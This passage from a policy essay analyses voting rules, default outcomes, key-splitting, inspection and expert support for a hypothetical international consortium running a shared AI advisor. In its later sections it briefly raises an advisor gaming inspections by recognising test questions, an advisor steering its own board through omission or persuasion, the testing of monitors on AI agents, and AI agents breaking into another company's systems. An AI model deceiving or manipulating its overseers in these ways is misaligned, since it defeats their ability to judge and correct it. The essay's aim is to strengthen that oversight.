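| Can the leader block alone? | Yes | No, it needs 3 other contributors or any 4 members | No, it needs 3 other contributors or any 4 members |
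| How can non-contributing states block alone? | With 49 states | With 4 of their 7 seats | With 4 of their 12 seats |
| Can a proposal pass against the leader's vote? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row explains most of the appeal of equal seats for outsiders. On the 12–12 board, the non-contributing states would need votes from nine of the twelve contributors to pass a proposal, but those nine would not have to include the leader.

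The non-contributing states might also need fewer states to block a proposal. If the nine states sharing a seat decide its vote by majority, five states in each of four seats could block a proposal, or 20 states in all. But this depends on how the opponents are spread across the seats. If all nine states in three of the seats opposed a proposal, along with four of the nine in each of the other seats, there would be 63 opponents. That is well over half of the non-contributing states, but they would control only three seats and could not block it. Under the GEF's rule, 63 opponents would always be enough.

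Equal seats would be a poor deal for the leader, which would pay almost half the cost and have one vote in 24. The four smallest contributors, which together pay 3 percent, could block a decision on the 12–12 board on their own, but the leader could not. The other members could also give the leader's computing time to someone else or publish an answer it wanted to keep private.

A government might tolerate being outvoted on a grant, as the United States was at the Green Climate Fund in 2024, but it would be unlikely to tolerate being outvoted on an answer with military value. A country that could build the advisor alone would therefore probably accept equal seats only for a limited list of decisions.

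### What happens if the board decides nothing?

The value of a veto depends on what happens if the board doesn't agree on a change. If the advisor needs the board's permission each year to keep running, four non-contributing seats on the 12–12 board could keep it off by blocking renewal, which would give them considerable bargaining power. If the advisor instead keeps running on its existing terms until the board changes them, the same four seats could only keep those terms in place. If those terms gave the leader 80 percent of the computing time, the leader and three other contributors could block any change to them indefinitely.

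The UN Security Council used a reversed default for its sanctions on Iran. Any permanent member can normally veto new sanctions. When the Council lifted its existing sanctions in 2015 under the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, it provided that they would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) records that the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. China and Russia voted for it but couldn't use their vetoes to stop the sanctions returning, because a veto can only block a resolution.

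A consortium's founding treaty could use the same method against a privileged member. For example, the leader's extra computing time might lapse every three years unless the board renewed it, which would require 20 votes.

Outsiders may sometimes be better off if the advisor keeps running when the board cannot agree. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which an official offers the public one budget to accept or reject, as school boards did in Oregon. Suppose the middle voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes going over or under that amount equally. If rejecting the proposal leaves last year's $8 million in place, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If rejecting it leaves the schools with nothing, the voter will accept up to $20 million. The proposer can therefore get more when the fallback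 is worse for the voter.

Suppose ministries and clinics in the non-contributing states rely on the advisor and use 20 percent of its time, and the leader proposes a budget that would cut this to 10 percent. If last year's terms continue after a rejection, the non-contributing states will reject the budget. If a rejection shuts the advisor down instead, they may well accept 10 percent, especially if the leader has another AI system to use in the meantime. The threat of a shutdown favours the side that can do without the advisor for longer, which is unlikely to be the poorer one.

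Who writes the proposal matters for the same reason. Under the Green Climate Fund's procedure, members vote on the version of a draft that the co-chairs judge to have the most support. As long as the co-chairs judge fairly, this prevents one country from giving the others a single text to accept or reject.

The leader could also improve its position slowly, through a series of votes. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (Nunnari, 2018) models three players who repeatedly divide a fixed sum. One player has a veto, and a proposal passes if that player and at least one other support it. If a proposal fails, the last division stays in force. In the model, the player with the veto gains a little at a time by offering one of the others a larger share to help take from the third, and eventually gets almost everything. Laboratory experiments showed the same gradual movement, which was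 faster when participants had less reason to care about future rounds.

Under the GEF's rule, the leader of the invented consortium would be in a similar position whenever the board divided computing time. It would probably gain much more slowly than in the model, because it would need 71 other states to agree instead of one other player, and states that noticed could organise against it.

Nunnari also tested limits on proposals by the player with the veto. Letting that player make fewer proposals only delayed the result, but barring it from making any prevented the result, because it could no longer improve on its original share. A consortium could likewise let only non-contributing states propose changes to the division of computing time. The leader might accept this more readily than equal seats, since it could still veto any cut to its own share.

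### Matching rules to decisions

A consortium could use different rules for different decisions. ITER requires unanimity for its budget, new members, changes in cost-sharing and the choice of its director-general, according to Forethought's survey. Requiring unanimity is workable with ITER's seven members but would not be with 120.

The table shows one possible way to apply the funds' rules to the consortium. It assumes a single board split 12–12 between donors and recipients, with a GEF-style double-majority vote among all 120 states for decisions that mainly concern resources.

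| Decision | If the board decides nothing | Rule for deciding otherwise | Who could block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding an applicant | A state that meets published conditions joins | Green Climate Fund's | 4 seats from either half, or any 5 |
| Changing the budget | Last year's budget continues | GEF's | The leader, or 49 states |
| Changing shares of use | Existing shares continue | GEF's, with proposals only from non-contributing states | The leader, or 49 states |
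| Allowing a dangerous kind of question | The advisor refuses it | Green Climate Fund's | 4 seats from either half, or any 5 |
| Banning an ordinary kind of question | The advisor answers it | Green Climate Fund's | 4 seats from either half, or any 5 |
| Publishing a secret method | It stays secret | Green Climate Fund's | 4 seats from either half, or any 5 |
| Changing the system's instructions | The old instructions stay | Green Climate Fund's and GEF's together | The leader, 49 states, or the seats above |
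| Suspending a member | It keeps its access | Green Climate Fund's | 4 seats from either half, or any 5 |
| Suspending the advisor | It keeps running | Multilateral Fund's, applied to 24 seats | 6 seats from either half, or any 9 |

Contributors have the best claim to a veto over the budget, since nobody can make them pay. Last year's budget would continue if no new one were approved, which limits how much they could demand in return for their agreement, at least until they stopped paying.

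Admission is different because the leader has a reason to keep some applicants out. Suppose a new contributor offered an extra eighth of the existing total. The leader's share would drop from 45 to 40 percent, and the other contributors could then reach 60 percent without it if they all agreed. A leader with a veto over admission could protect its other vetoes by refusing the money. Forethought's draft treaty avoids part of this problem by making it a major decision to exclude a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules, so the country would presumably get in unless enough members voted to keep it out.

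The board could not vote on each question to the advisor, so it would vote on categories. The most dangerous ones, such as how to disable another country's power grid, should probably start out forbidden. But if every category were forbidden until approved, four seats could stop everyone from asking about a crop disease because they disliked the country that wanted to know. Ordinary categories therefore need to be allowed until the board forbids them, and most of the argument would be about which questions count as dangerous. The founders would have to agree on at least a first list of dangerous categories, because whoever drew it up later would decide which default applied.

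Staff could handle the cases in between if the board could overrule them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, does this for technical restrictions. A technical body makes decisions quickly, and any member of the executive council can veto them. On a board of 24, that would let one member block a decision, which was the Green Climate Fund's old problem, so it would be more sensible to require at least four members for a veto.

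The board would also have to decide whether silence counts as approval. Under the GEF's rules of procedure, its Council can approve proposals between meetings if nobody objects, but at least two-thirds of the members must reply when a proposal involves money. A consortium could require the same share of replies before it opened a dangerous category. Otherwise a ministry with three people and a long list of papers might approve a proposal by not reading it in time.

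Publication is easier to manage if the board separates a warning from the method behind it. If the advisor finds a weakness in common encryption, members need to know which systems to replace, but not how to break them. The warning could go to every member after a short, fixed delay, while the method stayed secret until the board approved its release. Contributors would want a way to extend the delay when a warning alone might help attackers. They should have to win a vote to extend it, since otherwise the delay could become permanent.

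Changes to the system's instructions justify the strictest test in the table, because they could make all the other votes pointless. An advisor instructed to favour the leader could give every member its full computing time and still give some of them worse advice. Forethought's plan calls for limits on the instructions to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A consortium could put that prohibition in its founding treaty and let the board vote on the rest.

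Suspending the advisor should be the only fairly easy decision, because a mistaken suspension usually does less lasting harm than letting a faulty system run. On a 24-seat board, the Multilateral Fund's rule would require 16 votes, including at least seven from each half, while the Green Climate Fund's rule would require 20. But a suspension would hurt states that rely on the advisor more than it would hurt the leader, which could use a shutdown to extract concessions. Restarting the advisor after a fixed time, unless the board votes to extend the suspension, would prevent this.

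### Access beyond any vote

For most of the 108 non-contributing states, access to the advisor would matter more than a ninth of a board seat. The Green Climate Fund's rules offer one way to protect that access. Climate Funds Update's *Green Climate Fund* explains that all developing countries in the UN climate convention are eligible for the fund's money, even if they do not qualify for development aid. The fund also lists matters that its board cannot decide by vote, which lets a single board member block a policy that would bar some of these countries from grants.

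A consortium could apply the same rule to any policy that excluded a member from using the advisor. The rule would need more precise wording than the fund's, which covers only explicit exclusions. Otherwise, a majority could let a state keep its right to ask questions but make it wait six months for answers, or give it an older and weaker version of the system. The rule would have to cover which version of the advisor each member can use, how long it waits and how much computing time it gets.

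If the treaty reserved 20 percent of the advisor's time for the 108 non-contributing states, an equal division would give each state about 0.19 percent of the advisor's time, which might be a lot of expert advice for a small government. Some states would use little at first, so their unused time could pass to others in the group. The treaty could also reserve part of the 20 percent for the poorest members, much as the Green Climate Fund sets aside at least half of its adaptation money for the least developed countries, small island states and Africa.

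The fund's rule lets only board members object, a weakness that would matter more in a consortium. A state that shares a seat with eight others might find its representative unwilling to object on its behalf. Each state could have the right to object to its own exclusion, but then a state that had used the advisor to plan an attack could block its own suspension. A better solution might be to make an exception for misuse, allowing the board to suspend a state for six months under the ordinary 12–12 rule. Access would return automatically unless the board voted again.

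One argument against guarantees that a vote can't change is that nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in ten years, so a guarantee that seems harmless for today's advisor could be dangerous for a later one. For this reason, Forethought's plan is designed to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. But contributors could address most of this concern by limiting the guarantee to categories of question the board has allowed, and by stating it as a percentage of the advisor's capacity instead of a fixed amount.

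The leader would also give up much less by guaranteeing access than by granting equal seats, since it would lose some computing time but no control over the system. Forethought's draft offers non-members even less than guaranteed access, since they could buy access only to models the project had chosen to open. The members could presumably close those models again, and non-members would have no formal way to object.

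### Which half would China sit in?

Every rule that counts two groups separately needs a way to divide states between them. The division between developed and developing countries was roughly good enough for the funds. It works badly for AI, because China is a developing country under the ozone and climate treaties and also one of the two leading AI powers.

China makes use of both positions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes President Xi Jinping presenting the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. It also describes China as a global leader in AI.

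Suppose the second-largest contributor in the invented consortium, which pays 16 percent, is a developing country in this sense. If the consortium copied the climate fund's division, this state would sit with the 108 that pay nothing. It would need only three other seats there to block any decision, and it could win their votes by offering cheap access to its own AI systems. The developing-country half of the Green Climate Fund's board has three seats for Asia and the Pacific, according to the decision reproduced in Gender Climate Tracker's *Launching the Green Climate Fund*. If an AI power always held one of them, the rest of the region would also be left to share only two.

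The smaller states might still want a powerful ally there, since it could win terms for them, as China and India did in the ozone negotiations. But it would also have its own secrets to protect, so it might side with the leader on the questions that matter most to outsiders, such as when to publish an answer.

Dividing states by what they pay is simpler and would put the two AI powers in the same half, but places in the contributors' half would be cheap. The two smallest contributors in the example pay only 0.5 percent of the budget each. The leader could quietly pay that amount for three friendly states and gain enough votes to block any decision on a 12–12 board, for a total of 1.5 percent. A higher minimum contribution would make this more expensive, but it would also shut out countries that can afford only a little. Dividing by payment would also let a state with strong AI companies vote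 as an outsider if it chose not to contribute.

A third possibility is to divide states by AI capability. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) points out that it is hard to decide which countries are "AI-leading". Its suggested criteria include national capabilities, jurisdiction over the companies that build the most advanced systems, a concentration of experts, and developed regulation. These criteria would produce different lists, since a country could have many experts or developed regulation without having a large AI company. The draft superintelligence treaty starts with the clearest cases, the United States and China, which would initially make up its executive council and each hold a veto. The draft leaves open which countries would join them.

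A combined test would probably work best. A state would join the contributors' half if it paid at least 1 percent of the cost with its own money or had companies that trained the most advanced systems. All other states would join the other half, whatever their income. The consortium would need to repeat the test every few years to keep the division from becoming as outdated as the ozone fund's.

This division would not have to restrict membership. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared how 15 AI governance bodies and agreements admit countries. Some require shared values or a certain capability, some cover a single region, and others are open to every state. A consortium could be open to all and still use capability to decide which group each member voted in.

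China might object to sitting with the United States and its allies. It could worry that it would then be treated as a developed country under other treaties and expected to pay more, an expectation that Saudi Arabia has resisted at the Green Climate Fund. The consortium's members could specify in its treaty that the division applies only to AI. China might also prefer to lead its own organisation, where it wouldn't share a half with its main rival. That organisation had not yet specified who would pay and who would decide when Guey and colleagues wrote, a month before the signing in Shanghai.

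## What could leave outside states with votes but no influence?

A board's decisions count only if its members understand what they are voting on and whoever controls the computers carries the decisions out. A state that hosts an AI advisor could use it in secret or disconnect a member after a quarrel, whatever the board had decided.

### Locks and switches

Forethought's plan for an international AI project, in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, includes two safeguards against such a host. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that shut the computers down. The founders would also encrypt the system's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it answers, and each would hold a part. Six of the nine would have to agree to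 unlock them.

Forethought would split the weights only "if technically feasible". Encrypting the weights and dividing the key is easy. Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to split a key into nine parts so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. A government that stole an encrypted copy couldn't use it. But the weights must be decrypted for the system to answer questions. Once six founders decrypt them, a working copy sits in the memory of computers on the host's territory, and the host could try to take it. Some chips keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. This makes theft harder, though probably not impossible for a state with physical possession of the chips and plenty of time.

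The lock also works only if enough founders are willing to refuse to unlock the weights. The five English-speaking founders already share intelligence and would need only one of the other four to join them.

If any founder could use the switches alone, it could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. If several founders had to act together, the host might disconnect the switches before they did. In both cases, the switches would only let founders block the host from using the system on those computers, not restore access to a state that the host had cut off. The draft treaty attached to the plan specifies where the computers would be located but leaves out both the switches and the split weights.

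The two safeguards would still be worth having. If the United States seized the computers on its territory, the other eight founders would have the remaining half, and more than the six parts needed to unlock a stored copy, so they could keep running the advisor without the United States. An outside state would hold no part of the weights and no switch, so it could keep using the advisor only if those founders let it.

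In a consortium with a 12–12 board, each of the 24 seats could hold one part of the key to the advisor's weights, with 16 parts needed to unlock them. Neither half could unlock the weights alone, and any nine members could block it. To protect outside states from being cut off from the advisor, the treaty could also place a stored copy and enough computers to run it in two or three countries that pay nothing. Contributors would reasonably object that every extra site gives thieves another target. The sites would also depend on contributors for spare chips and new versions of the advisor, without which the stored copy would soon go out of date.

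### Who would notice?

Members that hold parts of the key can respond to secret use only if they find out about it, so they would need inspectors. Independent evaluators began working inside AI companies in 2026. That March, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that nuclear power, banking and meat production have had on-site inspection for much longer.

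In October Anthropic gave a METR team access much like an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can make the team remove sensitive information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

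METR published two reports on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the arrangement leaves room for public disagreement. The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Much of that evidence supported more than one interpretation, so readers have to take METR's judgement on trust.

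An outside state would find it hard to accept the host removing information from reports. The state would want to know how much of the advisor's computing time the host spends on its own research, which is also what the host would most want to remove.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company. The team may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;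 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and acknowledges that they do not provide employee-like access. The table compares these terms with what inspectors for non-contributing states would need.

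| | Transluce at OpenAI | Inspectors for non-contributing states |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Six weeks | As long as the advisor runs |
| Requests for more access | OpenAI decides | The host must give reasons for refusing, and the board can overrule it |
| Choice of staff | OpenAI must approve them | The non-contributing half chooses, and the host can reject individuals as security risks |
| Systems they can report on | Released models only | Every system on the consortium's computers |
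| Who gets the full report | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | A committee drawn equally from both halves of the board |
| Who pays the staff | Transluce | The consortium, from its common budget |

Evaluators at AI companies mostly ask whether a model might deceive people or escape its controls. Non-contributing states would also need their inspectors to find out who had used the advisor, for how long, and whether everyone got answers of the same quality. Inspectors could compare the computers' electricity use with the official record of questions, since a large gap would suggest secret work. They could also send the same question from two members' accounts and compare the answers.

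Such a test would have to cover the whole service, including the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A host could therefore give every member the same model and still keep a better advisor for itself. The host could also instruct the advisor to behave well whenever it recognised an inspector's question. Inspectors would do better to reuse ordinary questions from some ministries, with their permission.

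The host could also expel the inspectors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A treaty would make expulsion more embarrassing but would not prevent it. The treaty could add a penalty by barring members from using the split key to unlock any new version of the advisor while the inspectors were locked out. The host would still have the old version, which might be good enough for a long time.

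Contributors would worry, with some reason, about spies among the inspectors, because the team would answer to 108 governments. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies take precautions such as vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. A consortium could adopt all of these without letting the host edit the findings.

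### Contributors with systems of their own

Equal access to the shared advisor would be worth less if the main contributors had better AI advisors of their own. They could let the shared one fall behind, much as Intelsat's richer members lost interest in it once they had other ways to carry their calls. They could also threaten to shut it down, since that would hardly affect them.

Forethought's remedy is to stop members from building rivals. A member would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 calculations, and the training would be overseen to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. This is the strongest remedy proposed, but the plan's list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, includes enforcing the rules and not approving a member's training run. The United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could apparently approve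 its own run and then block any attempt to punish it. The condition also covers only AI research, so an approved model might still make an excellent advisor on medicine or diplomacy.

An effective ban would create another problem for non-contributing states, because it would leave them with no alternative supplier. At present they can at least play suppliers off against each other.

It might be more realistic to let contributors keep their own systems but require them to share improvements. If a contributor's government used a better advisor than the shared one for its civil ministries, the consortium would receive an equivalent within six months. Governments would almost certainly insist on excluding systems used by their armies and intelligence agencies. OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one model that it uses only internally, but will not let it publish anything about that model,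 and governments would be at least as protective of their military and intelligence systems.

### Who reads the technical papers?

Suppose the consortium's staff propose a change to the advisor's instructions and attach 200 pages of test results. The leading contributor can ask hundreds of specialists what the change would do. A small country's foreign ministry may have only one official who follows AI, and that official may also cover trade and fisheries. At the Green Climate Fund, members with few staff noticed serious problems only at the meeting, even though the papers covered more familiar subjects, dams and irrigation.

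The funds pay for some developing-country members to attend meetings. A consortium could also fund a technical office that works only for the non-contributing half of the board. It would read every proposal, run its own tests and brief the members before each vote. Thirty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is very little for a project whose largest training run might cost $1 trillion. Serious testing would cost more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That is at least $200 million a year from each, nearly as much as the whole Multilateral Fund will spend in an average year in 2027–2029.

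Qualified people would be harder to find than money, because few specialists can judge an advanced AI system, and many of them know one another. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would not be allowed to do an audit. This standard may be too strict for such a small field, but a non-contributing state could fairly ask whether its experts planned to work for the host next year.

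The office could train people from member governments for two years and then send them home, which would gradually increase the number of qualified people. Some would no doubt leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies.

Even well-trained specialists also can't settle whether a change is right for a particular country. A specialist can explain that a change would make the advisor more cautious about questions on fertiliser, because some fertilisers can be made into explosives. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how many farmers a country has and how much it fears bombings. The 108 governments would reach different answers, so an office that served all of them could not choose for them.

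### Four months between meetings

Fund boards usually meet two or three times a year. With three evenly spaced meetings, a problem that arose at a random time would wait two months on average for the next one, and up to four. That delay is tolerable for grants, but AI companies now release new models within such intervals. Inspections would add further delay. METR's review of Anthropic's July models, for example, appeared almost four months after the date it assessed.

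Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Somebody has to act on the findings, and the best approach is probably to let a few people act immediately and have the board review their decisions later. The 12–12 board could keep two members on duty, one from each half. Either member could pause a type of question or a new version of the advisor for 14 days, and the full board would meet online within that time to confirm or cancel the pause. If the board did nothing, the pause would end, and the same member could not repeat it without new evidence.

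The two duty members would need stricter rules for allowing something new, because no later review can take back an answer. They could allow it only in an emergency, and only if both agreed. During an outbreak, for example, a health ministry might need advice about a virus that falls into a forbidden category. The duty members could then open that category to the ministry for a week and record every question.

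Delegation shifts power to whoever is available at short notice, well informed and well staffed. A contributor's duty member could call a large AI agency at three in the morning, while a member from Lesotho might have only the technical office to consult. Later reviews also tend to be lenient, since a board looking at 40 emergency decisions that caused no visible harm will probably approve them all together. The Multilateral Fund's committee could safely leave much to its staff because it wrote the guidelines they followed, but an AI consortium would have to rewrite its guidelines far more often.

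### When the advisor briefs its own board

Busy members would be tempted to ask the advisor itself to summarise the 200 pages. It would do this quickly, in any language, and probably better than most human staff, but it would be describing a decision about its own instructions, budget or suspension.

Some of the AI's answers would be safe to accept from any source. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as code that a computer could check, step by step, against fixed rules of logic, so even a mathematician who completely distrusted the AI could accept the result. The checking program has to be sound, and the formal statement has to mean what people think it means, but humans can examine both directly.

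No program can fully check advice on whether to reveal a weakness in encryption now or in three months, because that advice depends on how fast attackers would work, how fast banks would respond, and how much harm to one group justifies protecting another. The advisor could even mislead the board without saying anything false, by listing three options and leaving out a fourth.

AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than random online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. People who change their minds do not always act on it, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour too. It also cites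 earlier findings that conversations with AI could shift attitudes by 10 percentage points or more.

A shift of that size could matter a great deal on a board where four votes from one half defeat a proposal. Suppose all twelve contributors support a proposal, and each of the other twelve members independently has a 40 percent chance of voting against it. Those twelve would block it 77 percent of the time, but only 51 percent of the time if the advisor reduced each member's chance of opposing it to 30 percent. Diplomats with instructions from their capitals are probably harder to persuade than participants in an experiment, although the officials who write those instructions might consult the advisor too.

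In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI framed its advice to favour what people were already inclined to do, yet on average it brought their choices closer together. The experiment had 1,500 participants and 10,000 conversations, covering 30 kinds of decision such as investing money and sharing it with others. An advisor that had the same effect on a divided board might help it reach consensus. But consensus is good for the non-contributing half only if the terms are good for them, and members who had moved towards the middle might no longer use a veto that they needed.

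Warning the members could help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) studied 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from those of most academic economists, and found that ChatGPT persuaded them less when they had first read that it was biased against their party. But the warning presumably protected some mistaken beliefs, and a board that learned to distrust its advisor would also ignore it when it was right.

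A better remedy is for the board to vote both before and after consulting the advisor. Before the consultation, each half of the board would write down the options it saw, and members would cast a secret trial vote. They would then hear the advice and vote again. If nine members changed sides, all toward giving the advisor more freedom, the board could wait and ask its technical office to examine the reasons. Comparing the votes would show that something had changed members' positions, but not whether the advisor had manipulated them or convinced them with good arguments.

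The board could rely only on people for decisions about the advisor itself, but this would be hard to keep up. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they had so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Inspectors of a shared advisor would face the same problem. They could use a system from a different developer, preferably one whose owner had no stake in the consortium. But if both systems had learned from much the same text, they might share blind spots, and a system from a rival power might have its own bias.
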